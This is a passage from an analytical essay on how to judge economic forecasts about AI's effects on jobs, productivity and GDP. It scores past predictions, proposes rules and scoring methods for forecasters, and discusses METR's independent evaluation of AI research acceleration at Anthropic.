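Hamel and Zanini also cite a survey of 6,000 executives in four countries, 89% of whom said AI had had no effect on their companies' productivity over the previous three years. Executives may miss small gains but would probably notice large ones. Hamel and Zanini's other main figure, that AI contributed 0.01% to productivity growth in 2025, is weaker because it comes from Arnon's projection, not from a measurement.

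Workers' own estimates suggest a much larger effect. AI users in the European Central Bank's survey said they saved a median of three hours a week, according to Cyprus Mail. That is about 8% of a 37-hour week. The share of workers using AI rose by 11 percentage points between 2025 and 2026. If the new users saved as much as the typical user and turned all the saved time into extra output, euro-area productivity would have risen by about 0.9% in one year, nearly as much as the 1.1% a year that Implement assumed for all causes together. Workers are probably overestimating the time they save, using it for something that doesn't add to output, or both. Humlum and Vestergaard's finding that workers report benefits but don't earn more fits either explanation.

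The growth forecasts for Britain already look hard to meet. Public First's estimate for Google, over £400 billion by 2030, works out to 1.8 percentage points of extra growth a year from 2023. But the British economy grew by little more than 1% a year in 2024 and 2025. If AI had added 1.8 points, the economy would have shrunk without it, which is hard to believe. The forecast could still come true if the gain follows an S-curve, with more of it in later years. If AI had added little by the end of 2026, though, it would have to add about 3 points a year until 2030.

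### Whether job losses are waiting for a recession

People who expect heavy job losses can argue that steady employment figures are weak evidence against their view, because companies wait for a downturn before replacing workers. Lichtenberg reports that economists at Goldman Sachs made this argument in October 2025 and that their colleague Joseph Briggs offered more evidence for it a year later.

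Briggs found that the share of Americans employed in routine jobs, such as clerks, secretaries and machine operators, stayed stable while the economy grew but dropped around the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and didn't recover. Across 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage-point rise in national unemployment.

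Companies have good reasons to behave like this. A manager with plenty of orders may not want to risk reorganising an office, but may have little choice once sales fall. But the historical evidence is less conclusive than it looks, because four recessions are a small sample and each had other causes of lasting job losses. For instance, many factory jobs moved abroad around 2001, and the pandemic closed offices and shops in 2020.

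If Briggs is right, job losses in the next recession should be worse in occupations that use AI heavily than in similar occupations that don't, and worse than those occupations suffered in earlier recessions. The lost jobs shouldn't return when sales recover, and output in these industries would recover well before employment. The argument would fail if occupations that use AI heavily lost no more jobs than in earlier recessions, or if employers refilled the jobs afterwards. Heavy losses during an expansion would also count against it, although they would support the broader claim that AI destroys jobs.

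Unemployment rose by about five points after the 2008 financial crisis. Briggs estimates that a rise of that size would cut employment in disrupted occupations by an extra 20% over five years. If those occupations employed a tenth of all workers, the extra loss would be 2% of total employment.

A recession could also make a bad forecast look right. A recession that added five points to the September 2026 unemployment rate of 4.2% would raise it to 9.2%, close to Amodei's range of 10–20%, without any contribution from AI. To credit his forecast, economists would need to show that occupations exposed to AI accounted for an unusually large share of the job losses.

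Forecasters can't use the recession argument to defend a forecast indefinitely either. Amodei gave a date and didn't make his warning conditional on a downturn. If the economy keeps growing until May 2030 and unemployment stays near 4%, he will have been wrong, even if a recession in 2032 brings heavy job losses. A forecaster who believes the argument should include the condition in the forecast, for example by predicting how many jobs AI will eliminate within three years of the next recession.

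### Where the forecasts stand in December 2026

"On course" in the table means only that the forecast agrees with the evidence so far. Small effects today could still be followed by large ones, so a forecast can be on course and turn out badly wrong.

| Status | Forecast | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | Simon, 1965: machines able to do all human work within 20 years | They could not in 1985 |
| Missed | Hinton, 2016: no need to train more radiologists | Radiologists are in short supply |
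| Missed | World Economic Forum, 2020: people and machines share working time equally by 2025 | Machines' share was about 37%, by employers' estimates |
| On course | ILO, 2025: more change in the content of jobs than widespread job losses | Use of AI has spread widely while total employment has held up |
| On course | Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues: unemployment of 5% in 2030 | 4.2% in September 2026 |
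| Not yet due | Amodei: unemployment of 10–20% | Due by May 2030; no sign of it yet |
| Not yet due | Goldman Sachs: up to 9% of workers displaced | Due around 2036, with most losses expected in recessions |
| Not yet due | Microsoft and Tech Council, Public First, Implement: large gains in GDP | Due between 2030 and 2035; Public First's forecast for Google needs much faster growth soon |
| Not yet due | Acemoglu, Arnon: small gains over about ten years | Due around 2034–35, and perhaps too small to detect |
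| Untestable | Gartner, 2017, and World Economic Forum, 2020: jobs created and eliminated | Nobody counts them |
| Untestable | Frey and Osborne: 47% of jobs at risk | Measures exposure |
| Untestable | CVL Economics: 203,800 jobs disrupted; PwC: 326 million jobs "impacted" | A job can count without anyone losing it |
| Untestable | PwC: a "prize" of $15.7 trillion | Ordinary growth in 2030 would not refute it |

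Korinek and colleagues' scenarios don't belong in the table, because they aren't forecasts.

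## Better practice for making and reading AI forecasts

Gartner and CVL Economics could have made their job forecasts testable by predicting something that a statistical agency already measures. Most other faults in AI forecasts are just as avoidable, and critics of stadium studies, such as Crompton and Wassmer, have described how to avoid many of them.

### Eight rules for forecasters

| Rule | Error it prevents | Evidence for the rule |
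|---|---|---|
| Name a measurable quantity and a date | Predicting something that no result could contradict | Forecasting tournaments |
| Publish the baseline | Choosing a baseline afterwards to suit the result | None yet; a proposal |
| Report net as well as gross effects | Counting work or spending that only moved | Stadium research, where measured effects fell far below gross forecasts |
| Give a range and show which assumption drives it | Presenting the most favourable case as the expected one | A proposal, though the OECD and others already do it |
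| Say who set and approved each assumption | Passing off a client's preferred number as a neutral one | A proposal; researchers have tested the effect of sponsors' control on trust, not on accuracy |
| Release the model | Hiding mistakes from outsiders | Individual cases |
| Publish checkpoints | Waiting until the final date to discover an error | A proposal |
| Return to score the result | Never learning which forecasters are reliable | Forecasting tournaments |

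The tournament evidence comes mainly from a contest that an American intelligence agency funded from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for clearly defined events, and those who did best in one year usually did well again in the next. But most questions closed within about a year, so the contest doesn't show that anyone can forecast GDP a decade ahead.

Releasing the model behind a forecast lets other people test its assumptions. In one case, a consultants' model showed two stadium developments bringing in more public money than they cost. *Estimating the Fiscal Impact of Stadium Developments* (2023) reran the model with more standard assumptions, and the surpluses became losses of $40–60 million in Worcester, Massachusetts, and $100–200 million in Cobb County, Georgia. Some models contain a client's confidential data, but a consultancy can usually publish the formulas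 and the other inputs.

With a simple model, it takes only a few minutes to find which assumption affects the result most. PMP Strategy estimates a €3.8 billion loss in music for 2028. Halving its cannibalisation rate for digital music reduces that loss by €1.0 billion, compared with €0.4 billion for halving the television and radio rate and about €0.5 billion for halving the growth of the whole baseline. The digital rate, 30%, therefore deserves the most scrutiny. The consultants could have stated beside it who proposed it, on what evidence, and whether it changed after the client commented.

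### Two claims rewritten

The studies behind CISAC's and OpenAI's best-known claims already contain most of the numbers needed to turn them into forecasts that someone can score.

| | CISAC on music | OpenAI on Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Published claim | AI "could" put 24% of creators' revenue at risk in 2028 | AI "could unlock" A$115 billion a year by 2030 |
| Quantity to score | Music royalties in 2028, at that year's prices, from societies that were CISAC members in 2023 | Share of suitable working hours in which Australian companies use generative AI in December 2030 |
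| Central forecast | €12.0 billion | 21% |
| 80% range | €10–14 billion | 13–33% |
| Implied effect | 24% below a baseline of €15.8 billion | GDP A$75 billion a year higher than without generative AI |
| Second test | AI tracks that replace human music take 18% of streaming revenue | Measured time savings in the companies surveyed |

Neither study attaches a probability to its results, so the 80% ranges are only illustrations. The royalties range assumes that AI takes 50% to 150% of the amount PMP Strategy expected. The Australian range runs from the analysts' slowest path to their fastest.

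The wording for CISAC excludes new members so that additions like the Mechanical Licensing Collective can't inflate the total. The forecast would already look doubtful in this form, because royalties would have to fall 9%, from about €13.2 billion in 2025 to €12.0 billion in 2028.

GDP would be a poor test of which of the analysts' three paths Australia is following. The paths imply that AI adds roughly 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 percentage points a year to growth, and ordinary fluctuations could easily hide the difference. A survey of companies could show which path is right, although someone would have to fund it and apply the study's definition of a suitable hour. If OpenAI really expects the fastest path, it should make 33% its central forecast and extend the range above it.

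### Scoring a range

The interval score is a standard statistical measure for scoring forecast ranges, and lower scores are better. For an 80% range, the score is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it.

Suppose three forecasters give 80% ranges for music royalties in 2028. The table scores them, in billions of euros, against two invented results.

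| Range | Score if the result is €12.1 billion | Score if the result is €14.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| €11.5–12.5 billion | 1 | 1 + 10 × 2.0 = 21 |
| €10–14 billion | 4 | 4 + 10 × 0.5 = 9 |
| €0–30 billion | 30 | 30 |

The forecaster with the narrow range easily gets the best score if the range contains the result, but is heavily penalized for false confidence if it doesn't. The forecaster who gave €0–30 billion was right both times but still scored worst, because a range that wide is uninformative.

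The penalty is ten because an 80% range should leave a 10% chance of a result above it and a 10% chance of one below. Raising the top of the range by €0.1 billion always adds 0.1 to the score, but it cuts the penalty by 1.0 if the result is above the new top. Raising it therefore improves the expected score only if the chance of such a result is greater than 10%. Forecasters get the lowest expected score by giving the range they believe.

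One miss proves little, since an honest forecaster should miss about one in five 80% ranges. If the results were independent, bad luck would cause three or more misses out of five only about 6% of the time. But forecasts about AI often aren't independent. If companies adopt AI faster than everyone expected, many ranges will miss together.

### Correcting a forecast by past errors

Once enough forecasts have been scored, their errors can help correct new ones. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher, developed a practical version of this idea, called reference class forecasting, for construction projects.

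Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, uses a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman to explain why forecasters should look at how similar projects turned out. Kahneman once joined a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, whose members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's most experienced member how similar teams had done. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

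The members had first taken what Kahneman calls an inside view, based on the details of their own plan. The expert's answer gave them an outside view, based on what had happened to others. In Flyvbjerg's method, the forecaster chooses a group of similar finished projects (the reference class), works out how far their results differed from the forecasts, and adjusts the new forecast to match.

Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi used past cost overruns to calculate "uplifts", percentages that planners of British transport projects add to their estimates. The uplifts for roads come from 172 completed projects.

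| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Uplift for a 50% risk of exceeding the budget | Uplift for a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 44.7% | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% | 23% | 55% |
| Roads | 20.4% | 15% | 32% |

*Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) gives the example of planners who estimate that a rail project will cost £4 billion. They should add £1.6 billion if they can accept an even chance of exceeding the budget, or £2.7 billion if they want only a 10% chance. The method adjusts the best guess and shows how uncertain it is.

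Flyvbjerg argues that poor data and models can't explain the errors, because such errors would average near zero and shrink as methods improved. But rail projects attracted on average 51.4% fewer passengers than forecast, and cost forecasts didn't improve in 70 years. This is strong evidence of bias, though planners whose cost estimates were too low by chance may have been more likely to win approval.

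There is less evidence that the correction works. Flyvbjerg cites experiments, including one in which new students rated their future performance more modestly after comparing their entrance scores with other students'. The British government adopted the uplifts in 2004, too recently for his paper to show whether they had made budgets more accurate. He also developed the uplifts on a government contract, so he wasn't a disinterested judge.

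The first recorded use was for a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters expected it to cost about £320 million, including an allowance for optimism. The engineering firm Ove Arup applied the uplifts and estimated that a budget of £357 million would have an even chance of being enough, and a budget of £400 million an 80% chance. Edinburgh later combined parts of two planned lines, so nobody can compare these estimates directly with the actual cost.

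Choosing a reference class for AI is much harder than choosing one for a tram. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes a five-step version of the method that makes the difficulty easier to see. The forecaster moves an initial estimate towards the average of the class, and moves it further if such estimates have been unreliable. A simple formula for this is:

corrected forecast = class average + reliability × (initial forecast − class average)

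Suppose a consultancy forecasts that AI will add 1.5 percentage points a year to growth. If earlier technologies added 0.5 points on average, and the reliability of such forecasts is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the corrected forecast is 0.5 + 0.2 × (1.5 − 0.5), or 0.7 points. If a different choice of technologies raises the average to 1.0, the corrected forecast rises to 1.1 points. With reliability this low, the result depends more on which technologies are used for comparison than on the consultancy's own forecast.

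Each obvious reference class for AI has a serious weakness. There are many studies of stadiums, but stadiums, unlike AI, do little to raise output. Old predictions about AI, such as Herbert Simon's and Geoffrey Hinton's, would lower a new forecast, but people remember them because they failed. Recent predictions of what AI can do would often raise it, since several have proved too low. Flyvbjerg acknowledges that new technologies make the choice of class harder and that the method may miss unprecedented results.

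Forecasters can still use an outside view for part of the calculation, the speed of adoption, because economists have records of how quickly many earlier technologies spread. The OECD used several of these technologies to set its range for adoption, while the Australian analysts used the internet as their only comparison.

AI companies will argue that their technology is different and needs a smaller correction. Flyvbjerg's *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) warns that adjusting the corrected forecast without objective evidence can reintroduce optimism bias. The same warning applies to rights holders who want to set aside TERA's failed piracy forecast because they see AI as a greater threat than file sharing was. They may be right, but they should have to support that claim with data.

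### Changing who controls the forecast

Flyvbjerg expects his method to help most when forecasters want to be accurate. City officials competing for national funds often don't, because a city that corrects its forecasts will lose to one that exaggerates. Collecting societies and AI developers have a similar incentive to exaggerate when they compete for legislators' attention.

He proposes independent review, with professional and even criminal penalties for people who consistently mislead. For AI forecasts, criminal penalties would probably do more harm than good, because honest forecasters will sometimes be badly wrong and many would stop publishing. A sponsor could instead hold back part of a consultancy's fee until the first checkpoint and pay it according to the forecast's score, though consultancies would charge more to cover the risk.

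Sponsors could also give up the right to veto publication and register each study publicly before it begins, so that they couldn't quietly drop an unwelcome one. Barrios and colleagues' survey suggests that readers would then trust the results more. But some sponsors would respond by paying for fewer studies, and others would take more care to hire a consultancy whose views they already liked.

Giving the same brief to two teams would roughly double the cost, but it would show how much the result depends on who does the work. In an unplanned example, Aghion and Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu, and the two estimates differed by a factor of ten. Someone other than the sponsor should choose the teams. The teams should also use different AI models to rate tasks, or they may make the same error and appear to confirm each other.

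Opponents could go further and design a study together. CISAC and an AI music company, for instance, could agree in advance on which streaming data to use and what result would count against each side. They might still disagree about the future, but they would have fewer ways to dispute the result. Such a study would be slow, and either side could stall it. It could also neglect people neither side represents, such as listeners who would gain from cheaper music.

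Standing panels of forecasters are closer to existing practice, because Karger and colleagues have already surveyed economists, AI specialists and superforecasters. A panel that answered the same questions every year could build a track record. The panel would need steady funding, and participants might drop out or copy the consensus. Short-term questions would produce scores sooner, but skill at forecasting next year's unemployment may not carry over to forecasting unemployment in 2035.

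Apart from panels, these remedies are largely untested for economic forecasts about AI. But developers have started to give outsiders access to their private data, and one recent case is well documented.

### What METR could and couldn't publish

Between August and October 2026, the non-profit evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Many forecasts of jobs and GDP depend on how fast AI improves, though the study itself made no such forecast. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and accepted free use of Anthropic's AI but no payment.

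Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. METR also showed how its main benchmark estimate of 1.9 times depended on its assumptions. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about task difficulty. It fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

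Access also let METR compare the public and private versions of an Anthropic report. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had already judged that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a survey.

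But readers can't check much of the new assessment. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason, that the details could help other developers move faster, is legitimate, but the removals leave readers relying on METR's judgement, much as they rely on a consultancy that keeps its model private.

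British legislators have had the same difficulty. On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give a parliamentary committee the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Confidential access would let a second group check the evidence, but the public would still have to trust that group.

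Terms of access can vary widely, even between the same two organisations. For an evaluation in September, METR (2026) wrote the first draft of a summary, which Anthropic could then review and edit. In October, Anthropic announced broader access for a METR team. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that Anthropic can't veto what this team publishes. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic adds that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. These terms are a better model than the September ones for anyone commissioning an economic study.

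METR's work also shows how hard it can be to score a forecast, because a single score can mislead when the measurement is very uncertain. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. This looks much too low beside METR's central estimate of about two, but METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3.

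Economists studying jobs would need even wider access. They would have to link a developer's records to its customers' payrolls to find out whether customers that use AI agents heavily hire fewer clerks. That would require the customers' consent and strong protection for their employees' privacy.

### A ten-minute check of a press release

1. Find out who paid for the forecast and what they want from governments, customers or investors. Treat this as a reason to look harder, not as proof that the number is wrong.
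2. Look at the verb. "Could", "exposed", "at risk" and "up to" usually mean that the number isn't what the forecaster expects to happen.
3. Write down the quantity, the date and who will measure it. If any of these is missing, nobody will be able to score the forecast.
4. Check whether a sum of money is for one year or for the whole period.
5. Check whether the forecaster is comparing the future with today or with a baseline.
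6. Look for the other side of the account, such as what AI costs, who loses business, or what creators might earn from licences.
7. For a forecast of yearly GDP, divide the gain by current GDP and then by the number of years. A$115 billion is about 4.3% of Australia's GDP, or 0.6 percentage points a year over seven years. The independent estimates run from about 0.1 to 1.3.
8. Search the release for a lower figure. If it gives only one number, assume that the full study may contain others, and don't repeat the headline as the expected result until you have checked.
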